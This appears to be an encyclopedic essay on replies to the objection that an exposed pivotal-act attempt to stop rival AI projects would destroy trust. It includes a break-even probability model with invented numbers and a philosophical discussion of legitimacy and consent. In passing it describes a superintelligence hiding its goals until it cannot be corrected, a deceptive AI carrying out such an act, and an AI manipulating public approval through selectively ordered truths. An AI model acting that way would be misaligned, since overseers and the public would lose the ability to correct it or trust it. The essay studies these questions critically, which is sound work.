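# Replies to the claim that an exposed pivotal-act attempt would cost too much trust

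## What a pivotal act is and why an exposed attempt would cost trust

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety, a pivotal act is a single decisive action, usually taken with very powerful AI, that ends the danger of anyone else building an AI that causes a catastrophe. The idea comes from the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Much of the public argument about it took place on internet forums in 2022, mostly over whether such an act is necessary and whether anyone could carry it out. A separate worry is that people might discover an attempt too soon or see it go wrong. Safer AI may depend on laboratories and governments trusting one another, and a visible attempt could destroy that trust for everyone working on the problem.

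### Why one unsafe project could be enough

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what the people in charge of it intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Misalignment is hard to rule out because developers do not write an AI's behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky (2026) explains in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that people write a fairly small program, the program adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person, and the numbers then produce behaviour that no human chose. He says current systems are not deadly on the scale he has in mind. He fears superintelligence, AI much more capable than people across the board, because it could conceal its goals until nobody could correct it. The laboratories have no settled answer to this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a researcher who believed Anthropic was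 "trying its best" but saw no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Even if one laboratory made its own system safe, its competitors' systems might not be. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the thing where it keeps being literally him doing this stuff*, gives this reasoning. If many groups deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work), at least one of them will destroy the world, so one of the first groups has to find a fast way to stop AGI from spreading.

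The risk of catastrophe grows with the number of builders. If, hypothetically, each of twenty projects carried an independent 5 percent risk, the chance that all twenty turned out safely would be 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. Real projects share methods and staff, so their risks are not independent, which lowers the combined risk from 64 percent toward 5 percent. Nobody knows the true risk for any of them. The argument relies on the expectation that builders will differ and that, with enough of them, at least one will be careless.

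### A guarded term and how it loosened

The fullest definition is in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to start. It defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry calls this a guarded definition, one that people should refuse to stretch, because anyone whose favourite project turns out to matter less than they hoped will want to argue that it is still "relevant" through some long chain of effects. Curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis do not count, because they would leave the alignment problem unsolved.

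Arbital explains pivotal acts with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic, and somebody keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Some of the entry's candidate acts don't involve stopping competitors. One is to run fifty simulated researchers at ten thousand times normal speed so that they have time to solve alignment. Arguments about trust concern acts in which one group prevents everyone else from building superintelligence.

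The forum user Raemon (2022) wrote in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that the term dated from 2015, but that people began to discuss it only around 2020 and most of them picked it up from context without reading the definition. They soon applied it to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter pointed out that a delay can qualify if somebody has a second plan for using the time, so a six-year delay is enough if that plan can work in six years. Another wanted to drop the term, arguing that it pushes people toward heroic gestures, whereas engineers make a nuclear power plant safe through many layers of ordinary precaution.

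Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the specialised chips on which developers train and run large AI systems. He uses it to illustrate the scale of what an act would have to accomplish, not as a plan. He argues for that scale in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, in a passage that Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes at length. Yudkowsky says there are no "pivotal weak acts", because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop some other project from destroying the world a year later. He argues that people cannot do the job without a powerful AI either, because their opponents are about as strong as they are. So the act requires a system that can do things its owners could not have worked out for themselves.

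That conclusion makes the trust problem worse than it would be for an ordinary secret project. Any AI capable of a pivotal act could also do enormous harm, and outsiders who learned of the plan would have only the AI owner's word that the AI was aligned and the plan's aim was limited.

### What it costs to intend one

The case against planning such an act comes mainly from Critch, an AI researcher, in two posts from the spring of 2022. The earlier one, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, restates the argument he wants to refute. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. If the first group to build a safe one allows other projects to keep running, one of those will probably build an unsafe one. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware. Critch accepts both premises, except that he would change "the group allows" to "the world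 allows", which removes the assumption that one group must do all the stopping. He argues that long before a laboratory has AGI, it will have built things that neutral and influential outsiders did not believe possible. It can show them the evidence, and they can help to regulate.

Readers objected to both halves of this argument. One asked why a safe and leading AI could not protect people by strengthening defences and deterring attacks, so that nobody would need to shut down the other projects. Another said that supporters of pivotal acts were not committing a fallacy, but just expected that the evidence would persuade nobody with power. Events in 2026 give Critch partial support. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said in September that development needs to slow down. But these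 three run the laboratories, so they are not neutral outsiders, and the article lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to any joint slowdown.

Critch's more serious complaint is that planning a pivotal act harms an organisation years before anyone attempts one. The organisation has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. They distrust neighbouring institutions, which then stop wanting to work with them. As the team grows, its members begin to distrust each other too, because a new colleague who voices an outsider's opinion starts to look like a potential defector. If the team ever obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut the team down or defend themselves. Meanwhile, staff change jobs and talk, so other laboratories learn that this one is prepared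 to violate their property. Those laboratories then race harder, partly to keep some control over the future and partly because they fear for their physical safety.

He thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down hardware by force in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AGI developers planning to do it themselves.

The second post builds on this to propose an alternative. One institution could impose a pivotal outcome, such as a world in which dangerous AI cannot run undetected, through a pivotal act. Or several states and companies could each put part of it in place, which Critch calls a pivotal process. The process would change the world piecemeal and would not keep "setting off alarm bells". He admits that it involves very hard coordination problems and does not predict that humanity will solve them. In the comments, Yudkowsky asks who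 would monitor every computer on Earth and what would happen to countries that refused. He explains that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these things are, and that a vague proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. This is a fair objection to Critch's example, which would need a good deal of coercion. It is weaker against the point about trust, because a process that needs many participants gives those who hold back a chance to object, which a secret act is designed to deny them.

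Another commenter doubted that intentions matter at all. They argued that an aligned AGI would advise its owners for or against a pivotal act on the merits, so the owners' earlier attitude would make little difference, and rivals who foresaw this would not race any harder. This argument works only if rivals believe in advance that another lab's AI will be aligned and that its owners will take its advice, and labs that believed this of one another would have much less to fear from the start.

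### From the intention to the attempt

Critch writes mostly about intentions. He argues that the damage begins while the act is still only a plan, and he says little about what follows an attempt that goes wrong. The objection about exposed attempts extends his argument from planning the act to attempting it, and most of the steps are in forum comments. Under Critch's second post, one reader argues that if many people in the AI safety community advocate a pivotal act, others will trust and cooperate with that community less. The reader adds that influence over AI depends on good relations with decision makers, and that planning a pivotal act harms those relations. In this argument, the loss of trust extends beyond one laboratory to everyone associated with it.

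In a different thread, a commenter argued that even an act approved by a few officials would blindside almost everyone else with influence over the world's future. The commenter expected the surprise to destroy trust and increase conflict, and thought the act more likely to raise the risk to humanity than to lower it, even if it delayed dangerous AI. A third commenter imagined a single person acting too soon and probably failing, after which the dangers of AI might become a taboo subject. These short, informal remarks describe how an attempt could destroy trust, but none offers evidence about how large the loss would be.

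One comment under Critch's first post helps explain why failure would be so damaging by describing a trade-off between technical and political power. A group with unlimited technical power would need nobody's agreement, and a group with unlimited political power would need no technology, but any realistic strategy needs some of each. A group that attempts a pivotal act is betting on its technical power. If the attempt fails publicly, the group has shown that it lacked that power and has also lost its political credit.

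Yudkowsky has since moved a long way toward legal measures. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) says that the institute has worked since 2024 to inform policymakers and the public that a global halt is needed. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that a ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere and that unlawful violence would "just scare and offend people". That essay is about individuals who attack a company or a researcher, which would leave the rest of the industry running. He does not discuss a group with an AI strong enough to stop everyone at once, so the essay is not a retraction of the older argument. But the best-known advocate of pivotal acts now has a treaty campaign that an exposed attempt could ruin.

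Put together, the trust objection runs as follows.

1. Somebody who attempts a pivotal act may fail, or others may discover the attempt before it works.
2. Those who learn of it will trust the actor less. Many will also trust other safety-minded actors less, meaning the laboratories, researchers, evaluators and campaigners who say that preventing an AI catastrophe is a main aim of theirs.
3. The cooperative route to safety, through agreements, regulation or joint action among laboratories and states, needs that trust.
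4. An exposed attempt therefore makes a safe outcome by the cooperative route less likely.
5. The loss is so large, set against the chance of success, that nobody should try.

Someone could accept every earlier step of the argument and still reject the last one, for example because they think, as Rob Bensinger of MIRI did in 2022, that the world's existing course has almost no chance of ending well.

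### Trust, legitimacy and justification

Trust here means willingness to rely on an actor, and to risk being harmed by it, because one expects it to keep its word and stay within limits. Legitimacy can mean either the right to impose a decision on others or people's belief that an actor has that right, and the two can differ. Justification means having good reasons. A neighbour who breaks down a door to shut off a gas leak may have excellent reasons but no right to run the household, and the family may be grateful but still trust the neighbour less and change the locks. Critch's first post originally spoke of "legitimate" regulatory efforts, and a commenter complained that the word blurs separate claims, such as that something does not work and that an authority has not approved it. Critch agreed and removed the word.

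In *AI and Trust*, Bruce Schneier (2023) distinguishes trust in someone's intentions, as with a friend, from trust in reliable and predictable conduct, which lets strangers deal with airlines and banks. After an exposed attempt, a laboratory could keep the first kind of trust and lose the second. Outsiders might accept that it meant to save everyone and, for that very reason, conclude that no promise would restrain it when it thought the stakes were high enough. Secrecy adds to the problem. Yudkowsky observes that people tolerate the force behind the law largely because they can predict and avoid it. They could not predict or avoid a pivotal act, because a warning would let its targets prepare.

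### Who would lose trust, and at what point

The public is probably the audience least able to tell safety groups apart, and so the most likely to blame them all. Yudkowsky cites statistics favouring nonviolent movements and says that factions that abandon their morals lose the sympathy of voters and politicians. His comparison is with civil movements, so it applies more directly to campaigners than to a company with a very powerful AI.

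Governments have more to fear and more ways to respond. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how other countries might see an American lead in powerful AI. They might expect the United States to use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, which could tempt them into preventive conflict. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats sabotage and preemptive attack as real risks between states with rival AI projects, and recommends transparency and verification to reduce them. An exposed attempt would confirm the suspicion that makes those risks serious. It would also make secrecy harder to forgive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust one another not to run hidden projects. Treaties can reduce the need for trust to some extent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation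 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes a "low-trust environment" and asks for enough verification to satisfy every party, but the parties would still have to let inspectors in.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes rival laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might gain from slowing together but each fears slowing alone. The proposals their leaders have floated depend on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation, according to Huamani and Chan. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that joint action breaks down when participants cannot count on one of them to do its part, and that the usual remedy is a commitment that either carries a penalty for breaking it or cannot be broken. If one laboratory were found to have secretly prepared to disable the others, its rivals would want much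 stronger commitments from it, and perhaps from each other.

An actor's own staff could lose trust in it, and they are also the most likely to expose the plan. Critch imagines a chief executive wondering whether employees who would break into other companies for the greater good might one day do the same to their employer. Staff who disagree with a laboratory's strategy already say so in public. Fortune (2026) reports the departure of an Anthropic researcher who described colleagues as "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to be as responsible. That belief about who should build AI is well short of a plan to stop others by force, but the case shows how readily people in a safety-minded laboratory come to think that only their own group can be trusted, and how an insider can make that view public.

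How much trust each audience withdraws would depend on how far the attempt got. If others find out early, the attempt has done no damage yet and the evidence concerns intentions, so the actor can say the plan was only a contingency or a joke. In 2022, Critch complained about people who joked ambiguously about such acts, because listeners who miss the exaggeration may be badly frightened. A habit of joking would also make the excuse harder to believe. If the attempt fails openly, the actor loses that excuse because outsiders have seen both its will to act and some of its means, and the danger from other projects is as great as before. The actor also can't count on practising until it succeeds because, as Yudkowsky remarked about burning all GPUs, people will notice the failures.

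A partial success may be the worst of these. Yudkowsky points out that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only slightly delay the deaths a superintelligence would cause, not prevent 5 percent of them. The benefit of a pivotal act comes almost entirely from completing it, but the grievance begins with the first laboratory it stops. Those it missed would have strong reasons to hurry and to hide their work. They may also be unable to tell whether they have seen all of a limited act or the start of an attempt to take over the world, and a government in that position would be rash to assume the act was limited. A partial success could still be useful if the delay were long enough for a second plan to work.

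These first three cases are exposed attempts in the strict sense. An act that succeeds openly is different because it removes the danger that cooperation was meant to address, so any loss of trust no longer affects whether that danger is averted. But the people it saved would still be under the power of the group that carried it out. Schneier notes that we sometimes have "no choice but to entrust ourselves" to the powerful, as with the only police force in town. A group that had just stopped every other AI project on Earth would have that kind of power without anyone having appointed it.

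## The trust objection as a calculation

Whether the objection holds depends on the size of the loss of trust and the chance of success. Nobody has measured either for a pivotal act, but a simple calculation can still show what someone would have to believe for an attempt to be worth making, and which of those beliefs each reply is meant to change.

### The chain of events

An attempt damages everyone's safety by way of trust only if events follow this order:

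attempt → failure → exposure → blame spreads to similar actors → less cooperation → lower chance of a safe outcome

Secret operations by governments give a rough idea of the early links. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counts every American attempt to replace a foreign government during the Cold War, 64 of them covert and 6 overt. *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble 2019) reports her finding that the covert attempts failed more than 60 percent of the time and that most did not stay covert. The failure rate is weak evidence about pivotal acts, because toppling one government is much easier than stopping every AI project on Earth, but the CIA had no superhuman AI. The record on secrecy is more useful, because a pivotal act would have far more targets and any of them might notice. Preble also reviews work by Austin Carson showing that rival powers often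 know about each other's secret interventions and help to hide them, for fear of escalation. Governments could likewise lose trust after a failed pivotal act while the public never hears of it.

The best evidence that blame spreads comes from medicine. In 2011 the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan, hoping to get DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. A newspaper revealed the ruse that July. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children born before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent in high-support districts relative to low-support ones. According to Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's summary for the Cato Institute, parents also became less likely to consult health workers when a child was ill, although almost none of those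 workers had anything to do with the CIA. Changes in the number of vaccination drives could not explain the fall. But the Taliban had been campaigning against vaccines since the early 2000s, and the ruse made their accusations believable, so blame may spread this far only where somebody is already working to spread it.

Some critics of AI safety are quick to blame a whole movement for one event. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By Monday, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, was predicting that the affair would make effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that campaigns on AI risk, even less popular. He quoted the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who raised the possibility of an "AI safety coup". OpenAI later reported that an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the decision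 did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Commentators had apparently blamed the movement for the wrong reason, but nobody has shown that it lost any cooperation as a result.

The evidence for the final link, from less cooperation to less safety, comes only from models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries racing to build powerful AI and puts the risk of catastrophe at 80 percent if neither slows down. A 12-month pause for safety research lowers the risk to 27 percent if both countries pause and to 29 percent if only the leader does, so an agreement that short adds almost nothing. Agreements help more with longer pauses, because a leader that paused that long alone would be overtaken. If both countries pause for 24 months, the risk falls to 7 percent. An exposed attempt that reduced this 24-month agreement to a 12-month pause by the leader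 would therefore raise the risk from 7 to 29 percent, and one that set off a full race would raise it to 80 percent.

Those figures apply only if the danger passes once the first country gets through its period of very rapid AI progress. If the second country's period of rapid progress is dangerous too, the same 24-month agreement still leaves a 79 percent risk, so losing the agreement to an exposed attempt would do much less harm.

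### The break-even probability

The model that follows is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. It needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that the act works.
- S is the chance of a safe outcome if it works. This is below 1 because the group's AI might turn out to be misaligned, or the group might misuse its power.
- B, the baseline, is the chance of a safe outcome by any route if nobody attempts an act.
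- e is the chance that outsiders find out about a failure.
- D, the trust loss, is how far the baseline falls if they do.

A partial success counts as a failure here. If the group holds back, the chance of a safe outcome is B. If it goes ahead, it succeeds with probability p and the chance becomes S. Otherwise it fails, and the chance is B − D if outsiders find out and B if they don't, which averages to B − eD. The attempt raises the overall chance of safety only if

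pS + (1 − p)(B − eD) > B

Subtracting B from both sides and collecting terms gives

p(S − B) > (1 − p)eD

The left side is the gain from success, weighted by its probability, and the right side is the expected loss of trust from failure. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p > eD / (S − B + eD)

If S is no higher than B, no chance of success is good enough.

Work on AI strategy already includes similar thresholds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates how confident a state must be of winning an AI race before breaking an agreement looks rational. If the risk of catastrophe without coordination is 10 percent and victory is worth one and a half times as much as the agreement, the state would need odds of winning of about 3 to 1.

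The table works through three cases with S = 0.8 and e = 0.9.

| View of the world's present course | B | D | Gain if it works (S − B) | Expected loss if it fails (eD) | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.315 | 0.51 |
| Pessimistic | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.135 | 0.18 |
| Nearly hopeless | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.045 | 0.06 |

Someone who thinks cooperation has an even chance of succeeding would want an act that is more likely than not to work. Someone who gives the world a 5 percent chance would accept an act with a fifteen-in-sixteen chance of failing, even assuming that an exposed failure destroys every remaining chance of safety.

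D can never exceed B, because a chance cannot fall below zero. In the worst case, every failure becomes public and reduces the baseline to zero, so the condition becomes pS > B. A commenter under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* guessed that most supporters would admit that a pivotal act has a low probability of success but think regulation is even less likely to work, which is nearly the same inequality. If so, they disagree with Critch mostly about B rather than the size of the trust loss.

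The quantities are also correlated. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post, argues that if no one carries out a pivotal act, AGIs will spread until somebody orders one to attack first, and that the first to attack will probably win. This is a case for a low B. A commenter replied that if the first attack wins, a pivotal act must be fairly easy, so p should also be high. The author agreed that the same capabilities serve both purposes, but answered that a successful act could still be bloody and that the worst actor might perform it, which would lower S. A pessimist about the baseline therefore can't simply reuse the other numbers from an optimist's estimate.

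### When the failure is itself a catastrophe

So far the calculation has included only one harm from a failed attempt, the loss of trust. The same forum post warns that a weak attempt could escalate to nuclear conflict, and that the danger is greater if a government makes the attempt. Critch adds that the AI carrying out the act might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its owners do not understand.

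Let h be the chance that a failed attempt is itself catastrophic and leaves no route to safety. The chance of a safe outcome after a failure is then (1 − h)(B − eD). The expected loss therefore grows from eD to eD + h(B − eD), which replaces eD in the break-even formula.

Suppose that a supporter of pivotal acts has largely won the argument about trust, so that B is 0.5 but D is only 0.05. The break-even probability is 0.13 without h and 0.31 with h at 0.2. Even if D were zero, the same h would put it at 0.25. Answering the trust objection therefore does not by itself justify an act. In the nearly hopeless case, however, this h hardly changes the break-even probability, because a failure already loses almost everything there was to lose.

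### Which quantity each reply changes

Each of the main replies amounts to using a different value for one of these numbers than the objection does. The last column starts from the hopeful case, where the break-even is 0.51, and changes only that number. The sizes of the changes are again invented.

| Reply | Disputed link | Change in the model | Example | New break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
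| Success would earn legitimacy afterward | None; it concerns what follows success | Raises S | S from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Trust is already low | Exposure to less cooperation | Lowers D | D from 0.35 to 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Trust would not matter in a crisis | Less cooperation to less safety | Lowers D while the crisis lasts | D from 0.35 to 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Cooperation may fail anyway | Less cooperation to less safety | Lowers B, which caps D | B and D both to 0.2 | 0.23 |
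| The cost falls only on those who plan an act | Blame spreading to similar actors | Lowers D | D from 0.35 to 0.175 | 0.34 |

Later legitimacy changes the threshold least, because it improves the outcome only if the act works, and the objection is about what happens if it fails. Even raising S to 1 would leave the threshold at 0.39.

Replies that lower D have more room, but D probably does not change smoothly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a trailing country, each of which switches from racing to pausing once it thinks losing control of AI would be costly enough. The switching point depends on whether the rival is also pausing. If states behave this way, a modest loss of trust could change nothing, or it could make a country that was only just willing to pause start racing again, and the other might then follow. An average D of 0.15 could represent a nearly certain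 small harm or a small chance of losing the agreement altogether.

### What the model leaves out

The formula adds up chances of safety without accounting for whose they are. In the hopeful case, a group with a 60 percent chance of success passes the test, and going ahead raises the overall chance of a safe outcome from 50 to about 55 percent. It also creates a 36 percent chance of an exposed failure, which leaves everyone with a 15 percent chance of safety, and almost none of those people agreed to the risk. Passing the test gives the group a reason to act, which is part of a justification, but not a right to impose the risk on others.

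The group must also estimate p for itself, and secrecy makes that harder. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the CIA's plan to invade Cuba, which later failed publicly. They gave the plan a "fair chance of ultimate success" but acknowledged that their judgment of the invasion force relied on second- and third-hand reports (State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*). They wanted an independent evaluation, but only if officers could carry it out without compromising the plan. "Fair" might mean 0.3 or 0.6, and in the hopeful case the threshold lies between them.

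A group planning a pivotal act would probably ask its AI for the estimate, since Yudkowsky argues that people could not work out such a plan alone. Current systems are poor at estimating their own chances of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some AI agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted 77 percent. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average chance of 62 percent on 87 open mathematical conjectures and solved nine, though it had some sense of which were easier. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports overconfidence of 13 to 41 percentage points in every model tested on computer tasks, slightly worse on the harder set. These are everyday coding jobs and mathematics problems, and a far more capable AI might estimate its chances better. But if the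 true chance were 10 percent when the AI said 62, the group would believe it had cleared the threshold in all three cases when it had cleared it only in the nearly hopeless one. The danger grows if several groups make such estimates independently, since the most overconfident group is the most likely to act.

Finally, the formula leaves out harm done before the moment of decision. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch says that the side effects of merely being willing to carry out a pivotal act might outweigh its benefit or prevent it altogether. Suppose that the racing he expects from other laboratories lowers the baseline from 0.5 to 0.45 before any attempt. A group that then calculates with the new baseline and the same D of 0.35 finds that its break-even probability has dropped from 0.51 to 0.47. The harm it did by preparing therefore counts in favour of going ahead. To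 avoid this, the group would have to make the decision before it started planning, using the baseline from that time.

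## Whether approval after the fact can make an act legitimate

John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who saw a person about to cross an unsafe bridge could seize them and turn them back if there was no time for a warning. Few people would complain afterward. Supporters of pivotal acts can argue that everyone alive during a race to superintelligence is in a similar position, because most people do not know they are in danger and there is no time to persuade them all. On this view, once people understood what the act had prevented, they would be glad that somebody had not waited for permission. Within a few years they would see the act as a rescue, even if it had first looked like a seizure of power, and their trust in the rescuers would recover.

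The reply claims that people would approve of the act and that their approval would make it legitimate. Surveys and election results can help show whether people reward someone for preventing a disaster they never saw. The philosophical question is how much their approval would count toward legitimacy if they gave it.

### Handing the future back

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gives the most developed version in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), where he answers people who ask whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over everyone's fate. He agrees that a small group should not directly decide how the future goes. In his view, the group carrying out the act should end the danger and then pass the question of what to do with the future to "some healthy process" that leaves room for moral growth. Until then it should avoid lasting decisions.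 He says locking in today's morals would be a tragedy, as it would have been if the Romans had locked in theirs two thousand years ago.

Soares expects the handover to go well. Once the danger was over, humanity could take as long as it needed to weigh its options. Researchers had already thought a good deal about how to hand that decision over, and he did not find the problem especially tricky. He adds that anyone able to align an AI well enough to end the danger would have shown unusual competence and sanity, and he expects such people to be more willing than most to give up the power.

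That last reason applies only to people who succeed. If success suggests competence and good sense, the public could take a botched attempt as a sign that the group, and others like it, lack both. Soares's evidence about motives is also narrow, since it comes from the alignment researchers he knew in 2022. The organisations now closest to having such an AI are large companies that answer to investors and governments.

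Several readers objected to the handover itself. One argued that there is no neutral procedure for working out what people value. Moral theories agree only up to a point, and any choice of how to continue beyond it will reflect the chooser's own values. A defender of the post replied that Soares had never promised a future without human values, only one that did not favour the operators' values over everyone else's. The defender expected few arbitrary choices on the questions that matter most. They also thought that people could agree more easily on a procedure that consulted all humans than on one that consulted only those whose names start with a vowel, even if the results were nearly the same.

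Another reader raised the harder case of someone who cares above all about preventing suffering. If the future is left open, torture remains possible, so this person has a reason to want certain things locked in. They would see even a handover that kept every promise as imposing a moral view they reject.

The critic who argued that no procedure is neutral did not see this as a disaster, because a procedure can reflect its makers' values and still be good. An inclusive procedure would also give fewer people grounds for complaint. But it could settle only what happens after the handover. The group alone would have decided to attempt the act and governed until then.

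### Good reasons and the right to rule

In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the political philosopher A. John Simmons applies the distinction between justification and legitimacy to states, and thinks most of his contemporaries blur it. A kind of state is justified if it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. A particular state is legitimate only if it has a right to impose duties on particular people, to have them obey and to coerce them if they refuse. Simmons takes the distinction from John Locke, who held that only the free consent of the people ruled can give a state this right.

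Simmons compares states to businesses. A company may be efficient, generous and good for everybody, but it has no right to bill people who never became its clients. Giving people benefits they did not ask for also does not create a right to direct them. A successful pivotal act would be an unrequested benefit on the largest possible scale. Saving everyone's life might completely justify the act, but on his view it would not give the group a right to decide afterwards who may build a data centre.

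The reply has a better chance if it draws on Immanuel Kant. On Simmons's summary, Kant held that nobody's rights are secure outside a state, and that a neighbour who lives beside me under no common law injures me simply by doing so. Everyone therefore has a duty to accept such a law, and the state has authority even if its subjects never consented to it. A laboratory building superintelligence fits this description much better than most neighbours do. A supporter of pivotal acts could say that every developer already has a duty to stop, and that a group that makes them stop takes nothing they were entitled to.

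Simmons objects that a duty to join some lawful order does not explain why anyone must obey a particular one. The objection is stronger against a pivotal act than against a state. Even if all developers ought to stop, it does not follow that one of them may appoint itself to stop the rest, and two rival groups could each use the same argument to justify stopping the other.

Some philosophers use "legitimacy" to mean only a moral permission to coerce, which gives nobody else a duty to obey. An act with good enough reasons behind it might be legitimate in that sense while the rescue lasts. But the group would also need others to accept its control between the rescue and the handover, and a permission to coerce would not oblige them to accept it.

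### Consent that arrives late

If a right to rule requires consent, perhaps the consent can come afterward. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s in connection with paternalism. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter 1977) defines paternalism as coercion whose main purpose is the welfare of the person coerced. Gerald Dworkin had suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child wager that the child will later see the wisdom of it. Carter developed this into a general condition, which Van De Veer (1979) reproduces in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*. The person must consent explicitly, before or after, or be disposed to consent if asked or given relevant information.

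The clause about information suits the reply because the group could say that most people, who know little about AI, would consent if they understood the danger. But the clause also leaves the group to judge which information is relevant, and people who know a lot about AI disagree about pivotal acts.

Van De Veer found it mysterious that consent given today could cancel a right that someone still had yesterday. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that each standard objection to later consent applies equally to consent in advance, which everybody accepts. He also distinguishes consent from gratitude. For Chwang, consenting to an act means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to redress. Suppose a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad about how things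 turned out and still demand compensation for the bag.

This defence of later consent weakens the reply, which relies mostly on people being glad afterwards. People saved from extinction would have good reason to be glad, but a government whose data centres the group had disabled could be glad too and still prosecute the group.

Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* that an act can wrong someone even if they later don't mind it. She imagines a surgeon who is very good at predicting which patients will like cosmetic work, and so adds some while repairing a patient's broken nose, though the patient has clearly refused it. The patient wakes up and loves his new nose, but Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him. In a variation, the patient wakes up upset and stops minding after a few years. Sun finds it implausible that the surgeon's conduct becomes acceptable as the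 anger fades. Her argument covers only what others do to a person's body, and she allows that property may follow different rules, so it applies more to the risk of death that a pivotal-act attempt imposes on everyone than to the damage to hardware.

A defender of the reply could also argue that rescuers do not need later consent. According to the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, pulling someone back from a bridge is justified even if that person later condemns it, as long as nobody knew beforehand that they would object. Once the person objects, any further interference is wrong. A pivotal act fits both conditions badly. The group would know beforehand that rival laboratories and governments objected, since those objections are much of the reason for secrecy. It would also have to keep interfering, because the danger would return as soon as somebody started building again.

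In each of these examples, the person coerced is also the person protected. A pivotal act coerces developers and governments, largely to protect everyone else, so approval from billions of bystanders is not consent from the people whose projects it stopped. Carter ends her article by saying there is nothing paternalistic about giving a majority a policy it wants, which Van De Veer finds a curious thing for her to say. Simmons is stricter and holds that a state can be legitimate for those who consented and illegitimate for their neighbours.

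Taken literally, his standard would let any single holdout deny that the act was legitimate toward them, and hardly any existing government meets it. Supporters of the reply can fairly propose a less demanding standard, such as approval by a body that already had the authority to allow or forbid the act.

### Approval that the act itself produced

Approval counts for little if the actor manufactured it, no matter who gives it. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, treat a government as legitimate to the extent that its subjects believe it is. Simmons objects that a state could then increase its own legitimacy through "indoctrination or mind control". People have often come to feel obliged to rulers whose only hold over them was irresistible power, and the same could happen after a pivotal act.

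Chwang defends later consent but takes the problem seriously. He says that if a scientist brainwashes people into approving of what the scientist did to them, their opinion from before the brainwashing counts for more. That test doesn't work for children, who grow into their parents' values without ever having held others, so for them he looks at how the approval came about. He distinguishes brainwashing, which bypasses a person's reasoning, from ordinary education, which doesn't, but leaves the exact boundary for others to work out.

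Adults alive at the time of a pivotal act could compare their later opinions with their earlier ones, but people born afterward would know only the world shaped by those who carried it out. A commenter made a similar point about Soares's Romans, arguing that morals always seem to have improved over time because people judge past morals by the ones they ended up with. A society that grew out of a pivotal act would likewise judge the act by the morals it ended up with.

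Powerful AI makes this much worse. An AI that could stop every rival could probably also explain the act to each person in the words most likely to persuade them. It could do this without lying, by choosing which true things people heard first. If the actor had only asked the AI to explain things well, the actor might not know whether the AI had manipulated anyone. A commenter on Soares's post saw a related danger in the handover. If an AI works out what people would value on reflection by modelling their reactions to highly optimised material, it may arrive at changes they would reject today.

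An honest group could avoid using its AI to influence the debate, not interfere with the press, and wait several years before asking whether people approve of the act. These precautions would help, but outsiders would find it hard to confirm that the group had taken them. The best tools for checking would be powerful AI systems that the group did not control, and the act is meant to prevent systems much like these.

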